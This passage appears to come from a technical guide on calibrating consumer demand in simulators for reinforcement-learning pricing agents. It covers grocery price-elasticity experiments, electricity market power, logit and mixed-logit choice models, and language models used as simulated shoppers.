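Roemheld's main objection is that the result implies implausibly high profits. At an elasticity of −0.34, raising prices by 20% would reduce the amount the chain sells by about 7% and increase its revenue by about 12%. Kroger, a large chain of the same kind, has a net profit margin of 2–3%, which Roemheld estimates the price rise could lift to 13–15%. His estimate is, if anything, low, because the chain would also buy fewer goods. For example, a chain with sales of £100, goods that cost £78 and other costs of £19.50 would increase its profit from £2.50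 to about £19.60. Grocery chains are unlikely to have overlooked this for decades.

However, the calculation assumes that the elasticity of one product also applies when every price in the shop rises. Roemheld points out that some prices in the experiment went up while others went down, so the cost of a full trolley hardly changed. A shopper who pays 20p more for pasta sauce and 20p less for cheese has no reason to try another supermarket, but she probably would try one if her whole bill rose by 20%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a general price rise, and the thin margins of grocery chains are compatible with weak responses to single prices.

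That leaves the question of why the chain doesn't raise prices one product at a time. Bray and colleagues suggest that a shop with a high price can lose the rest of a customer's purchases, or lose the customer for years. Very few such losses can outweigh the gain from the higher price. Suppose 100 customers each buy a jar of sauce for £2 that costs the shop £1.50. At an elasticity of −0.34, raising the price to £2.20 cuts sales to 96.6 jars and increases the profit on sauce from £50 to £67.60. Suppose also that each customer buys £60 of other groceries, on which the shop makes 22%, or £13.20. If two of the three or four people who stopped buying the sauce now do their whole shop elsewhere, the shop loses £26.40 of profit on other goods, which is more than the £17.60 it gained on sauce.

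A simulator can go wrong even if its elasticity is accurate. Real shops don't exploit shoppers' weak response to a single price because they could lose sales of other goods and because customers remember last month's prices. Most simulated sellers face neither constraint, so setting the elasticity to −0.34 usually reproduces the weak response without the reasons not to exploit it.

### Unnoticed prices, empty shelves and curved demand

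Roemheld also suspects that the experiment understated the response to price. Stores may not have charged the assigned prices. Shoppers may have missed price changes that weren't marked with a sign. And if a product sold out at a low price, recorded sales would be lower than demand.

Empty shelves can't be the only reason sales respond weakly to price. They hide the extra demand from a price cut, but they don't explain why sales hold up when prices rise. Bray and colleagues looked separately at prices above and below the old regular price and found the same weak response in both ranges.

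Inattention is a more plausible cause. If shoppers do not notice that pasta has gone from £1 to £1.10, the shop earns the extra 10p, and in that sense the weak response is a fact about shoppers. But the response is weak only because the change is small, and it would not stay weak if the price rose to £5. It may also be stronger on a website that sorts offers by price.

The other evaluator, who was anonymous, questioned the word "bias". The random prices covered a different range from the usual ones, and elasticity normally varies along a demand curve, so the two methods may have measured elasticity at different points on the curve. On this view, the problem is the formula, which gives each product the same elasticity at every price.

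A straight-line demand curve, the most familiar kind, cannot explain the gap, however. If its elasticity is −2 at the regular price, it is −1.14 at 20% below that price and −4 at 20% above, so no part of the range comes near −0.34. A straight line is also least elastic at discounted prices, yet the usual price changes, which were mostly discounts, produced the strongest response. Only a more unusual curve would fit, such as one where many people wait for a deep discount and the rest hardly look at the price. The evaluator agreed that the gap was probably too large for this explanation alone.

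The Unjournal's *Can a food-demand elasticity carry the weight we put on it?*, a survey still marked as provisional, summarises the authors' replies. They reported that stores followed the assigned prices more than 95% of the time, and that using the prices shoppers actually paid gave similar results. Both findings rely on till records, which can't show whether every shelf label was up to date. The gap remained after the authors added checks for unnoticed prices and empty shelves, and matched comparisons by store group, period, starting price and size of change.

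Bray, Stamatopoulos and Sanders (2024) softened their paper's title to *Observational price variation in scanner data does not reproduce experimental price elasticities*. They kept the average elasticity of −0.34 and added that splitting the estimates by price level and size of change does not remove the difference between observational and experimental estimates.

The replies make a simple technical error less likely and weaken the argument from curvature. The experiment is better evidence than the scanner-data studies for small, unannounced changes to single grocery prices, because its prices were random. But it covered only one chain and nine categories. Someone building a grocery simulator should probably run it with elasticities of about −0.3, −1.1 and −2, and distrust any result that holds for only one of them.

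### How far the grocery result stretches

The experiment randomly changed prices by at most 20% at a time, but a learning agent may raise its price tenfold. If the elasticity stayed at −0.34 at every price, a shop that charged ten times the regular price would keep 46% of its sales, and there would be no finite best price. If demand instead followed a straight line with the same elasticity at the regular price, sales would stop just below four times that price, and a finite best price would exist. At 20% above or below the regular price, the two curves differ by only about 1%, so it would be hard to tell them apart even with a very large experiment in that range.

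The response to a price change can also strengthen or weaken over time. When a storable product is discounted, shoppers stock up, which makes the response in the first week look stronger than it will be in the long run. Bray and colleagues found that the response to a change in the regular price weakened over the following weeks. They also found that demand was still inelastic when prices had stayed within a narrow band for up to 12 weeks, though only 3% of the experimental prices lasted that long. The 1994 experiment kept its prices for more than 40 weeks, with a similar result.

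Other reactions take longer. People find a cheaper shop, change a habit, or buy a car that uses less petrol. Even if a simulator models these reactions, its episodes may be too short for them to affect what the agent learns. Suppose a shop's goods cost it 75% of the regular price, and it raises that price by 20%. At an elasticity of −0.34, its monthly profit immediately rises by 69%. If the higher price also drives away 2% of the remaining customers each month, monthly profit takes about 26 months to fall below its old level. An episode in the three-seller simulator lasts 24 months, so an agent there would earn more in every month by charging the high price. If the simulation never ended, and the agent discounted later profit by that study's factor of 0.99 a month, the regular price would be worth about 75% more than the high one. Builders who model customers leaving should therefore make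 episodes long enough for the losses to count, or add the value of the remaining customers to the final reward.

It also matters which sellers raise their prices. In the experiment only one chain did, so −0.34 is that chain's own elasticity for a single product. Surprisingly, this is weaker than the textbook's market-level figure for beef, most likely because supermarket shoppers rarely know what a nearby shop charges for pasta. Buyers on an online marketplace see rival offers on the same screen, so the grocery figure is a poor guide to a market like the one Hazenberg and colleagues simulated, where four sellers offer the same products.

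Rosenthal-Kay and colleagues measure the residual elasticity, which includes competitors' responses to a price change as well as shoppers' responses. It is weaker where rivals usually follow a price rise. This elasticity is right for a simulator with one agent and no modelled rivals. A simulator with several learning sellers already produces the rivals' reactions, so it needs the elasticity with rivals' prices held constant. Otherwise it counts those reactions twice and makes high prices look safer than they are.

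### Electricity, where demand really is almost flat

The textbook table that lists a price elasticity of −0.59 for beef lists −0.20 for electricity. Demand responds even less within a single hour, because most households pay a tariff that doesn't follow the hourly wholesale price. They keep using electricity as usual when it becomes scarce and the wholesale price rises.

In many wholesale markets, generators offer power at a price, the market operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and the most expensive accepted offer sets the price for everyone. Suppose four generators each have 300 megawatts of capacity and costs of £40 per megawatt-hour, and the market caps the price at £1,000. If demand is 1,000 megawatts, any three of them can supply only 900, so the fourth can ask for £1,000 and still sell the last 100. It would then make an hourly profit of £96,000, compared with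 no profit at an offer of £40.

An agent that learns to bid at the cap in this market has found market power that a real generator in the same position would also have. Such a generator is called pivotal, because the market can't meet demand without it. Market power is one reason wholesale markets have price caps. An agent bidding at the cap therefore doesn't prove that the simulator is faulty.

Even when demand is inelastic, a generator acting alone can raise the price to the cap only if the others can't meet demand without it. If demand falls to 880 megawatts, the other three generators can supply everything, and an offer of £1,000 sells nothing. The same happens at 1,000 megawatts if twelve firms own 100 megawatts each, since any eleven of them have enough. A realistic bidding agent should therefore bid at the cap in tight hours and lower its offers when there is spare capacity. If it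 stays at the cap on nights when demand is low, either the agents are coordinating or the simulator has a flaw. Since the profit in tight hours depends almost entirely on the cap, the simulated cap has to match the real one.

### Telling a loophole from an opportunity

The electricity and grocery cases suggest a test that compares an agent's strategy with evidence about real buyers:

1. Record how high the agent's price goes, how long it stays there, and which other products and sellers become more expensive at the same time.
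2. Find the highest price at which there is evidence of what real buyers do under those conditions. A randomised trial is best. Ordinary sales records are weaker evidence, especially if most of the price changes were promotions.
3. Limit the agent to that price and calculate its profit again. The part of the gain that disappears rests on guesswork about demand.
4. For the part that remains, calculate how many customers would have to leave altogether to cancel it.

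Hazenberg and colleagues' MADQN sellers achieved a 44-fold revenue gain. If we generously assume that the grocery experiment applies to a gift wholesaler, its evidence supports price rises of about 20%. A rise of that size adds 18% to revenue at the simulator's own elasticity of −0.072, and 13% at −0.34. The rest of the gain depends on prices that nobody has tested, so the third step removes nearly all of the 44-fold gain.

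The pivotal generator passes the test, because real wholesale electricity prices do reach their caps when power is short, and households can't switch to another grid. The 10% increase in the price of pasta sauce passes the third step, because it is well within the range of the experiment, but the fourth step is inconclusive. Losing two customers in a hundred would cancel the gain, and a simulator that sells only sauce can't show whether they would leave.

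## Choice models for more varied and responsive consumers

A target elasticity describes how shoppers respond at one price, but a pricing agent will try many. The simulator needs shoppers who match the evidence at ordinary prices and stop buying when the price gets high enough. Economists usually produce this behavior with a choice model, in which each simulated shopper compares the available products with the option of buying nothing.

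### The logit model with an outside option

Suppose that seller j's mug is worth this much to shopper i:

u_ij = a_j − b·p_j + e_ij

Here a_j is the mug's general appeal, b is how strongly the price puts people off, and e_ij is the shopper's own random taste. Buying nothing is worth e_i0, another random term. The shopper takes whichever option is worth most. If the random tastes follow what statisticians call a type I extreme-value distribution, seller j's share of all potential shoppers is

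s_j = e^(a_j − b·p_j) / (1 + Σ_k e^(a_k − b·p_k))

The 1 in the denominator is the outside option. A higher price shrinks the top of the fraction towards zero, while the bottom can't fall below 1, so sales fall towards zero too. The slope is

ds_j/dp_j = −b·s_j·(1 − s_j)

and multiplying by p_j/s_j gives the own-price elasticity:

ε_j = −b·p_j·(1 − s_j)

As with the South African loans, the elasticity gets stronger as the price rises and eventually passes −1, so there is a finite best price.

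If all sellers charge the same price p and raise it together, the market-level elasticity is −b·p·s₀, where s₀ is the share of shoppers who buy nothing. Without an outside option, this elasticity is zero.

The two formulas are enough to build the mug market from the first section, where three sellers each sold 100 mugs a week at £10, with a firm-level elasticity of −3 and a market-level elasticity of −0.5. Matching both elasticities gives b = 0.425 per pound and 340 potential shoppers, 40 of whom buy nothing at £10. If all three sellers charged £20, this market would buy about 33 mugs a week instead of 300. With a unit cost of £5, even a perfect cartel would charge only about £12.80.

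The assumed number of potential shoppers strongly affects the market-level elasticity. If the builder keeps the firm-level elasticity at −3, the market-level elasticity is −0.14 with 310 potential shoppers and −2.3 with 1,000. Nobody observes the people who thought about buying a mug and didn't, so the number is always partly an assumption. Nevo (2000), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Estimation of Random-Coefficients Logit Models of Demand*, takes the market for breakfast cereal to be one serving per person per day, and advises checking how much the results change with the definition. A simulator builder who has evidence on both elasticities can instead use them to work out the number of potential shoppers.

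Estimating the plain logit model is easy, because the formula for the shares rearranges to

ln(s_j / s₀) = a_j − b·p_j

This is linear in price, so an ordinary regression can estimate b if prices varied randomly or the analyst has an instrument for them.

The model's simplicity makes both its elasticities and its switching patterns unrealistic. When shares are small, elasticity is nearly proportional to price, so a £4 mug has about half the elasticity of an £8 mug, whatever the customers are like. An agent that prices a whole catalogue will therefore learn to set higher percentage margins on cheaper goods purely because of the formula. In Nevo's example of switching, when the price of a children's cereal rises, the buyers who switch go in equal numbers to another children's cereal and to a plain nutritional one if those two have equal market shares.

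Some models use the logarithm of price instead of the price itself. The elasticity is then −b·(1 − s_j), which levels off at −b as the price rises. If b is 1 or less, there is again no finite best price, with or without an outside option.

### Different kinds of shoppers

Real shoppers differ in how much they care about price. The simplest way to include this is a latent-class model, which divides shoppers into a few types with their own values of a and b. A product's total share is the average of its shares among the types, weighted by their size. The classes are "latent" because nobody observes who belongs to which, so the analyst has to infer it from repeated purchases by the same households:

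1. Guess the size of each class and its coefficients.
2. For each household, calculate how probable its purchases would be in each class, and from that the probability that it belongs there.
3. Fit each class's coefficients again, weighting households by these probabilities, and update the class sizes.
4. Repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose 10% of households are loyal and buy at a high price with probability 0.8, while the others do so with probability 0.2. A household that buys at the high price on three out of three occasions has an 88% probability of being loyal. The analyst repeats the fitting with two, three and four classes, and keeps the number that best predicts the choices of households left out of the fitting.

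A random-coefficients model, also called mixed logit, gives every shopper a separate b, drawn from a continuous distribution. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, developed the standard way to estimate it, which needs only each product's price, characteristics and market share. Nobody has to observe a single purchase by an individual. The procedure is roughly this:

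1. Guess how widely tastes and price sensitivity vary, and draw a large number of simulated shoppers.
2. Find the average appeal of each product that makes the simulated market shares equal the real ones.
3. Explain these appeals by price and product characteristics, using instruments. What is left over is appeal that the data do not record, such as a brand's reputation.
4. If the leftovers are still correlated with the instruments, change the guess and start again.

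Market shares can reveal differences between people. Nevo illustrates this with three products: A and B are very similar, and B and C have equal market shares. When A's price rises, plain logit predicts that B and C gain equally. If B gains more, people must differ in their taste for what A and B have in common, and the size of the gap shows by how much. Measuring this requires data from several markets or periods in which prices or products changed. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (2004), in *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data*, got good estimates of such switching from a more direct source, car buyers' second choices.

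In *Best Practices for Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP*, Conlon and Gortmaker (2020) provide free software for the method. They found that the search in step 4 rarely gets stuck on a wrong answer if the data are informative enough.

### How variety can raise the best price

Adding different kinds of shoppers does not by itself make demand more elastic. It can do the opposite.

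For example, a market might have 1,000 shoppers and a product that costs nothing to make. Each shopper buys at price p with probability e^(−bp), where b is 0.5 for 90% of shoppers and 0.05 for the loyal 10%. If everyone had b = 0.5, the best price would be £2. With the loyal shoppers, it is about £2.60, which brings in £866. Charging £20 would bring in £737.

With 15% loyal shoppers, the best price jumps to about £20:

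| Price | Buyers | Loyal share of buyers | Elasticity | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 448 | 30% | −0.73 | £897 |
| £3.30 | 290 | 44% | −1.00 | £958 |
| £4 | 238 | 52% | −1.07 | £951 |
| £6.60 | 139 | 77% | −1.00 | £919 |
| £10 | 97 | 94% | −0.77 | £967 |
| £20 | 55 | 100% | −1.00 | £1,104 |
| £40 | 20 | 100% | −2.00 | £812 |

As the price goes up, the price-sensitive shoppers leave first, and by £10 hardly anyone is left except loyal customers. Total demand therefore becomes less elastic, although each shopper's own demand becomes more elastic. Revenue has one peak at £3.30 and a higher one at £20.

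The switch happens when the loyal share passes roughly 12.3%. The best price is about £2.80 in a market with 12% loyal shoppers and £20 in one with 13%, yet at a price of £2.60 their sales differ by less than 2%, which ordinary data would hardly reveal. The builder needs evidence about the loyal minority at prices that have already driven most people away, and such evidence is seldom available.

A curve with two peaks also distorts comparisons between learning algorithms. An agent that changes its price in small steps may stay at £3.30, because raising it further reduces profit at first. An agent that explores widely will find £20. The second agent will appear better, but if the loyal shoppers in the simulation are based on guesswork, its advantage only reflects that guess.

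This isn't peculiar to a model with two groups. Goldszmidt, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Price Elasticities in Logit Demand Models*, show that the same thing happens in most random-coefficients models. If price sensitivity has a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and most shoppers usually buy nothing, the elasticity is approximately

ε ≈ −m·p + v·p²

The first term is the plain logit elasticity. The second arises because price-sensitive shoppers leave as the price rises, and it outweighs the first at high prices. Demand is most elastic at p = m/(2v), where the elasticity is −m²/(4v). Above that price, the elasticity moves back towards zero. On this approximation, demand is never elastic if the standard deviation of price sensitivity is more than half its mean.

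That is not an extreme case. Goldszmidt and colleagues fitted several such models to an American retailer's toothpaste sales. In the one where only price sensitivity varies, its mean is 1.37 and its standard deviation is 0.67, with prices in dollars per ounce. The formula then gives an elasticity that is strongest at $1.53 an ounce, where it is about −1.05, and positive above $3.05. The approximation is rough at such prices, but using this model with a pricing agent would be risky without a price ceiling.

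### Shoppers who hardly mind the price

The positive elasticity arises because the normal distribution has no lower limit. With a mean of 1.37 and a standard deviation of 0.67, about 2% of the simulated shoppers have a negative b, so raising a product's price makes them like it more. In a market of 1,000 shoppers, about 20 will buy at £1,000, producing £20,000 of revenue, and they will want the product even more at £2,000.

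Cutting the distribution off at zero is the obvious repair, but it isn't enough. Suppose b is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that nobody likes high prices. With purchase probability e^(−bp), the average revenue per shopper is

R(p) = 1 − e^(−p)

which rises for ever. There are always a few people with a b so close to zero that a higher price pays, and with any production cost at all, profit keeps growing noticeably.

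Daly, Hess and Train (2012), in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, worked out which distributions cause this kind of problem. Willingness to pay for a feature is the value of the feature divided by b, so it explodes when b is near zero. Their results for common choices are:

| Distribution of b | Average willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| Normal | Does not exist |
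| Normal, cut off at zero | Infinite |
| Uniform, starting at zero | Infinite |
| Triangular, starting at zero | Finite, but with infinite variance |
| Lognormal | Finite |
| Uniform, triangular or cut-off normal, starting above zero | Finite |

Simulation hides this fault by producing finite averages. Daly and colleagues estimated what travellers would pay to save an hour, running the simulation ten times with ten million random draws each. With the uniform distribution, the true average is infinite, but the simulated averages were around £60, give or take £14. With the normal distribution, discarding the most extreme 1% of draws gave a stable and sensible-looking £7.24, but that figure depended on how much the analyst chose to discard.

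A pricing simulator has the same weakness because it contains a finite number of shoppers. If it draws 1,000 values of b uniformly between 0 and 1, the smallest will be around 0.001, and that one shopper could make a price of £1,000 worth charging. An easy test is to redraw the shoppers with a different random seed and retrain the agent. If the learned price changes a lot, it depends on a few shoppers.

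There are several remedies, and each puts an assumption where the loophole was.

**A lower bound on b** guarantees a finite best price, but it also partly determines that price. In the two-group example, £20 is just 1/0.05. Daly and colleagues mention that some people find a hand-set bound unacceptably arbitrary, and that the bound can sometimes be estimated from the data. A latent-class model has the same effect if b is well above zero in every class.

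In their car study, Berry and colleagues gave buyers a **budget** by replacing the price term with a multiple of log(y − p), where y is the buyer's income and p is the price. As the price approaches y, the value of buying falls without limit, so nobody spends more than they have. This works for cars but does little for mugs if y is annual income, because a household with £30,000 would barely register the difference between £10 and £100. For mugs, y should be what a household might spend on such things in a month. Many later studies instead divide the price coefficient by income, which is easier to estimate and makes richer shoppers less sensitive to price, but doesn't limit what they can spend.

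The model can give each shopper a **maximum price** above which they never buy. If nobody in the two-group market with 15% loyal shoppers would pay more than £9, the best price is £3.30 again. If the limit is £10, the agent charges £10, because that earns £967, compared with £958 at £3.30. The limit should therefore be based on evidence, such as the price of the nearest substitute. It should also differ between shoppers, or the agent will settle just below the price at which they all stop buying.

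**Estimating willingness to pay directly.** Daly and colleagues think perhaps the most straightforward solution is to rewrite the model so that willingness to pay is itself a coefficient, and to choose a sensible distribution for it. This avoids dividing by a number near zero.

### Responses over time

So far the simulated shoppers have no memory. A real shopper's response to today's price depends on what she paid last time, what is in her cupboard and what other shops charge.

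Memory of past prices usually enters as a reference price, which follows the actual price with a delay:

r(next week) = 0.8·r + 0.2·p

Shoppers then react to the gap between p and r as well as to p itself, and normally mind a rise more than they enjoy a cut. This realistically makes sudden increases costly, but it opens another loophole, because the agent can raise the price slowly. An increase of 30% at once puts the price 30% above the reference. If the agent spreads the same increase over a year, at half a per cent a week, the price is never more than 2.5% above the reference. The reference price won't stop a slow climb, so the ordinary response to p has to be strong enough to do so.

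Consumers' search for other sellers matters when price increases are large. Suppose a shopper looks elsewhere only when her usual seller charges at least £1 more than she expects to pay at other sellers. If she expects to pay £10 elsewhere, she ignores a rise from £10 to £10.50, but at £12 she looks around and probably leaves. A population of shoppers with different thresholds responds weakly to small increases and strongly to large ones. That could reproduce the supermarket experiment's elasticity of −0.34 without assuming that the same elasticity holds when prices rise tenfold.

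A simulator that ignores stockpiling can overstate the revenue from discounts. The typical American grocery product goes on promotion about once in seven weeks and sells 29% of its volume that way, according to Hitsch and colleagues. Suppose 100 households each use one packet of pasta a week. If the price falls from £2 to £1.50 for a week, and every household buys four packets and then none for the next three weeks, the shop sells 400 packets for £600. Without the discount, it would have sold the same 400 for £800. In a simulator that doesn't track what households have at home, they buy four packets each in the discount week and still buy one a week afterwards. The shop then sells 700 packets for £1,200, and a pricing agent learns to hold sales all the time. The fix is to give each household a stock that purchases add to and meals use up, and to make the household less likely to buy while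 its stock is high.

Finally, customers can leave permanently. The simulator can make the chance of another visit depend on how good the last one was, so a few bad visits lead to a long absence.

### RetailSynth

Xia, Arian and colleagues (2023), in *RetailSynth*, built a simulator that contains some of this. The team, from the consulting firm Bain & Company, published the code. Each week, every simulated customer makes four decisions:

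1. whether to visit the store;
2. for each category, whether to buy anything in it;
3. which product in the category to buy;
4. how many units to take.

Customers are more likely to buy from a category when its products are attractive, and more likely to return to a store after a visit when the store has many attractive products. Each customer's sensitivity to a product's price is a customer factor multiplied by a product factor, so some customers are more price-sensitive across all products, and the prices of some products matter more to all customers.

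Xia and colleagues calibrated the model to a year of purchases by more than two thousand American households, with about 26,000 products in 300 categories. They adjusted the parameters until the simulated distributions of store visits, category purchases, product choices and quantities resembled the real ones. All four matched well, scoring above 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. The simulated baskets were less realistic, because the model treats buying pasta and buying pasta sauce as unrelated decisions.

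However, they did not fit the price elasticities, and only calculated them afterwards to check that they varied between customers and products. The published parameters imply some odd elasticities. The average price coefficient is nearly −13 and applies to the logarithm of price. If the price of one product among many rises by 1%, an average customer's demand for it falls by about 12%, several times the usual estimates. If prices across a whole category rise by 1%, demand falls by only about 1.1%, and by about 0.85% for the least price-sensitive third of customers.

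Because the model uses the logarithm of price, these responses don't get stronger as prices rise. In the calibrated version, store visits don't depend on current prices either. An agent that set one product's price would therefore stay close to cost, while an agent that set prices for a whole category could raise them almost without limit. This didn't affect Xia and colleagues' tests, which compared discount policies averaging 3% to 24% off. To train an agent that can raise prices, the model should probably use price itself instead of its logarithm, and make store visits depend on what the basket costs.

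The simulator does capture the trade-off between immediate revenue and keeping customers. Xia, Narayanamoorthy and colleagues (2024) used it in *Simulation-Based Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalized Retail Promotions* to train agents that decide which customers get which coupon. When everyone received the same coupon, bigger discounts of up to 40% kept more customers but brought in less revenue. The agents learned from 50 weeks of records on 100,000 simulated customers who had received random coupons, and then chose the coupons for 20 weeks. The best three agents earned about 12% more than a policy of no coupons and also kept more customers. They mostly gave 50% off to price-sensitive customers and nothing to the others.

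But coupons can only lower prices, so these agents never tested how the customers react to high prices. The agents were also rewarded for revenue, which makes a discount look cheaper than it is.

### Matching the average and the spread

*Advancing Retail Data Science* (2024) found no well-defined framework for judging synthetic retail data, so the builder of a simulated shopping population has to choose which facts matter. For a pricing agent, these are the average elasticity, how much it varies, and how it changes with price.

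Published elasticities vary more than true ones because each estimate contains random error. If the estimates for 100 products have a standard deviation of 1.5, and their typical standard error is 1.2, the true standard deviation is about √(1.5² − 1.2²), or 0.9. The correction can be large. For the median brand in Hitsch and colleagues' data, a chain could distinguish only 7.5% of its stores' elasticities from its local average with 95% confidence. A simulator that copied the raw estimates would contain very elastic and very inelastic stores that don't exist, and the agent would exploit the inelastic ones.

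It also helps to take all the targets from one study, because differences in method otherwise look like differences between products. *Does Price Elasticity Vary with Economic Growth?* (Gordon, Goldfarb and Li, 2013) provides 456 comparable elasticities, covering 19 grocery categories over 24 quarters. On average, shoppers became more sensitive to price when the economy weakened, but in six categories they became somewhat less sensitive. A simulation that runs for several years might include these changes.

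Variation in elasticity across products is distinct from variation in price sensitivity across shoppers. Products can have different elasticities even if all shoppers are alike, and two products with the same elasticity can have very different mixtures of customers. Household records and data on second choices are the best evidence about the mixture. Without them, the builder can look at how the elasticity changes as the price rises, because the departure of price-sensitive shoppers affects it. A language model simulating shoppers might also suggest a mixture, but the builder would need to check it against the same evidence.

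The builder has to fit the average and the spread together. Suppose the target in the two-group market is an elasticity of −2 at a price of £4. A single group with b = 0.5 matches it exactly. If the builder then makes 15% of the shoppers loyal, the elasticity weakens to −1.07. No value of b for the other shoppers makes it stronger than about −1.07, because when they are more sensitive they stop buying at lower prices, and loyal shoppers then make up more of the remaining demand. Reaching the target requires a smaller loyal group, for example 3% of shoppers, with b = 0.7 for everyone else.

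Even a carefully fitted model can be wrong about individual products. The toothpaste retailer that Goldszmidt and colleagues studied had randomly assigned prices in 4,512 stores for nine weeks in 2022, so the researchers could measure the response to each product's price directly and compare it with the models' predictions. The model in which only price sensitivity varied explained 4.5% of the differences between products in this response. Letting other tastes vary independently as well reduced this to almost zero. The best model, which let price sensitivity be correlated with tastes for brands and other features, explained 12%.

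Goldszmidt and colleagues recommend allowing for that correlation, either directly or by letting income affect both price sensitivity and other tastes. Doing so makes sense for a simulator too, since people who insist on one brand may well care more or less about its price than others do. But 12% is not much, and it came from an unusually large experiment. An agent that learns to raise the price of one toothpaste and cut the price of another may be responding to differences that exist only in the model. Where a retailer has tested some prices at random, the builder can give those products their measured elasticities and use the choice model only for the rest.

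Before training, the builder should run the earlier price tests on the finished model, raising each price alone and then all prices together. A second peak in profit, or an elasticity that drifts back towards zero, means the results depend on a few price-insensitive shoppers. The builder should then count these shoppers and check what evidence there is that they exist.

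## Language models as simulated shoppers

Anyone using a choice model has to decide what kinds of shoppers exist and how much each kind minds a high price. Large language models seem to offer a shortcut, because they have learned from so much text that they can answer as a pensioner on a tight budget or a student buying jeans. So far, these simulated shoppers choose products fairly realistically, but their response to price depends heavily on how the question is worded.

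The usual method has five steps:

1. Describe a shopper, called a persona, by age, income, shopping habits and so on.
2. Describe a product in words or pictures and state its price.
3. Ask the model whether this shopper would buy, or how likely a purchase is.
4. Repeat this for many personas and average the answers, which gives the share of shoppers who buy at that price.
5. Repeat everything at other prices to get a demand curve.

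Yes-or-no answers give a noisy estimate of a probability. If the true probability of buying is 50%, the share of "yes" among 50 answers is typically off by about 7 percentage points, and a pricing agent will favour prices where the noise happened to make demand look higher. Setting the model to give only its most likely answer makes things worse. A price cut that raises the probability from 49% to 51% then switches every answer from no to yes, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% changes none of them. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, instead use the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers just before it gives one. In their demand study, this cut the computation needed for a sufficiently accurate estimate by a factor of up to 20. The method measures the model's answers more precisely, but can't show whether people would answer the same way.

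### Demand that rose with price

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) compared a language model's answers with people's. They priced 40 supermarket products at 11 levels each, from zero to twice Walmart's regular price. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 50 times at each price whether it would buy the product. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative of the population, answered the same kind of question.

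Among people, average demand fell steadily as the price rose. The model's demand first rose and then fell, even excluding the answers at a price of zero. The rising part gives a pricing agent an even stronger incentive to raise the price than flat demand does, because a higher price brings in more customers as well as more money from each.

Gui and Toubia attribute the problem to details missing from the prompt. In an experiment with people, the shopper and the shop already exist when the researcher picks a price, but a simulated shopper exists only in the prompt, so the model has to fill in the rest, partly from the price. When Gui and Toubia asked the model what the customer had paid last time, what a competing product cost and how many days were left before the product expired, all three answers rose with the stated price. Raising the price of a carton of milk therefore also made the milk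 fresher and the shop more expensive, in effect.

In the notation of causal inference, the model was estimating P(buy | price = p), the probability of a purchase when the observed price is p. A pricing agent needs P(buy | do(price = p)), the probability when someone sets the price to p and changes nothing else. This is the problem of endogenous prices again, except that the misleading correlations come from the model's training text.

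Stating the missing facts in the prompt has had mixed results. Adding demographic details improved the average demand curve but did not fully correct it. In the researchers' Coca-Cola example, simulated customers who were told a competitor's price bought if the seller's price was at or below it and refused if it was higher. A pricing agent facing this demand would match the competitor exactly and expect to keep every customer, but real shoppers are often inattentive and care about more than price. In another test, as the researchers expanded the personas from 14 characteristics to 30, the errors shrank at first and then grew, possibly because the model overweights anything the prompt mentions.

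### Describing the experiment to the model

Telling the model that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range reduced the error for every model Gui and Toubia tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Both errors are very large. Always answering "50%" would give an error of at most 0.5, which is lower than the original simulation's average.

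Training the model further on the human answers helped much more. After training on three groups of products, GPT-4o-mini predicted demand for a fourth group with an average error of 0.113 if the prompts explained the random prices, and 0.134 if they did not. The researchers then mixed in Amazon purchase records, which contain no refusals to buy. The error rose to 0.233 without the explanation but only to 0.120 with it. A builder who trains on both experiments and ordinary sales records should therefore label the source of each record. These tests used new products but the same range of relative prices, so they did not measure accuracy at prices above twice the regular one.

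*Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, January 2026) tested a similar fix on five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. With an ordinary prompt, none of them reproduced the human pattern. GPT-4o's written reasoning described a price of zero as a likely mistake, so its shoppers turned down free goods. When the researchers added a short description of the experiment, demand fell as price rose in all five models.

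GPT-4o's repaired demand curve slopes down, but it may still be much too flat. Nearly everyone buys at the lowest prices, and about 40% still buy at twice the regular price. If the curve is roughly a straight line, the elasticity at the regular price is only −0.43. A seller whose unit cost is 70% of the regular price would then earn the most by charging just over twice the regular price, around the highest price tested. The human answers are a weak check on the curve's slope because they also came from a survey in which nobody had to pay.

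### Fitting the answers to real sales

In *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, Huang and Wang (2026) use a year of online sales data for 100 popular trouser styles from the clothing chain H&M. They group customers by age, purchase frequency, usual price and favourite category, and turn the 50 largest groups into personas. GPT-5-mini receives a persona, a description and photo of the trousers, and a list of prices, and returns a probability of buying at each price. Huang and Wang don't assume that these probabilities are accurate. Listing all the prices in one question makes it clear that only the price differs, which may avoid the problem that Gui and Toubia found.

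Let q_k(u, p) be the probability the language model gives for persona k buying product u at price p. Huang and Wang correct each probability, average the results and simulate a day's sales D:

T(q) = σ(a + b·ln(q / (1 − q)))

Q(u, p) = α₁·T(q₁(u, p)) + … + α₅₀·T(q₅₀(u, p)) + α₅₁·0

D ~ Binomial(N, Q(u, p))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The parameter a raises or lowers all the probabilities, and b stretches or shrinks the differences between them. Because b must be positive, the correction never changes the order of the probabilities. The weights α add up to one, and the last weight belongs to a persona that never buys. N is the number of customers who see the product in a day.

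The fit looks for the values that make the recorded sales most probable. H&M's records leave out days without a sale, so the fit uses the probability of selling d pairs given that at least one was sold:

P(D = d | D > 0) = P(D = d) / (1 − (1 − Q)^N)

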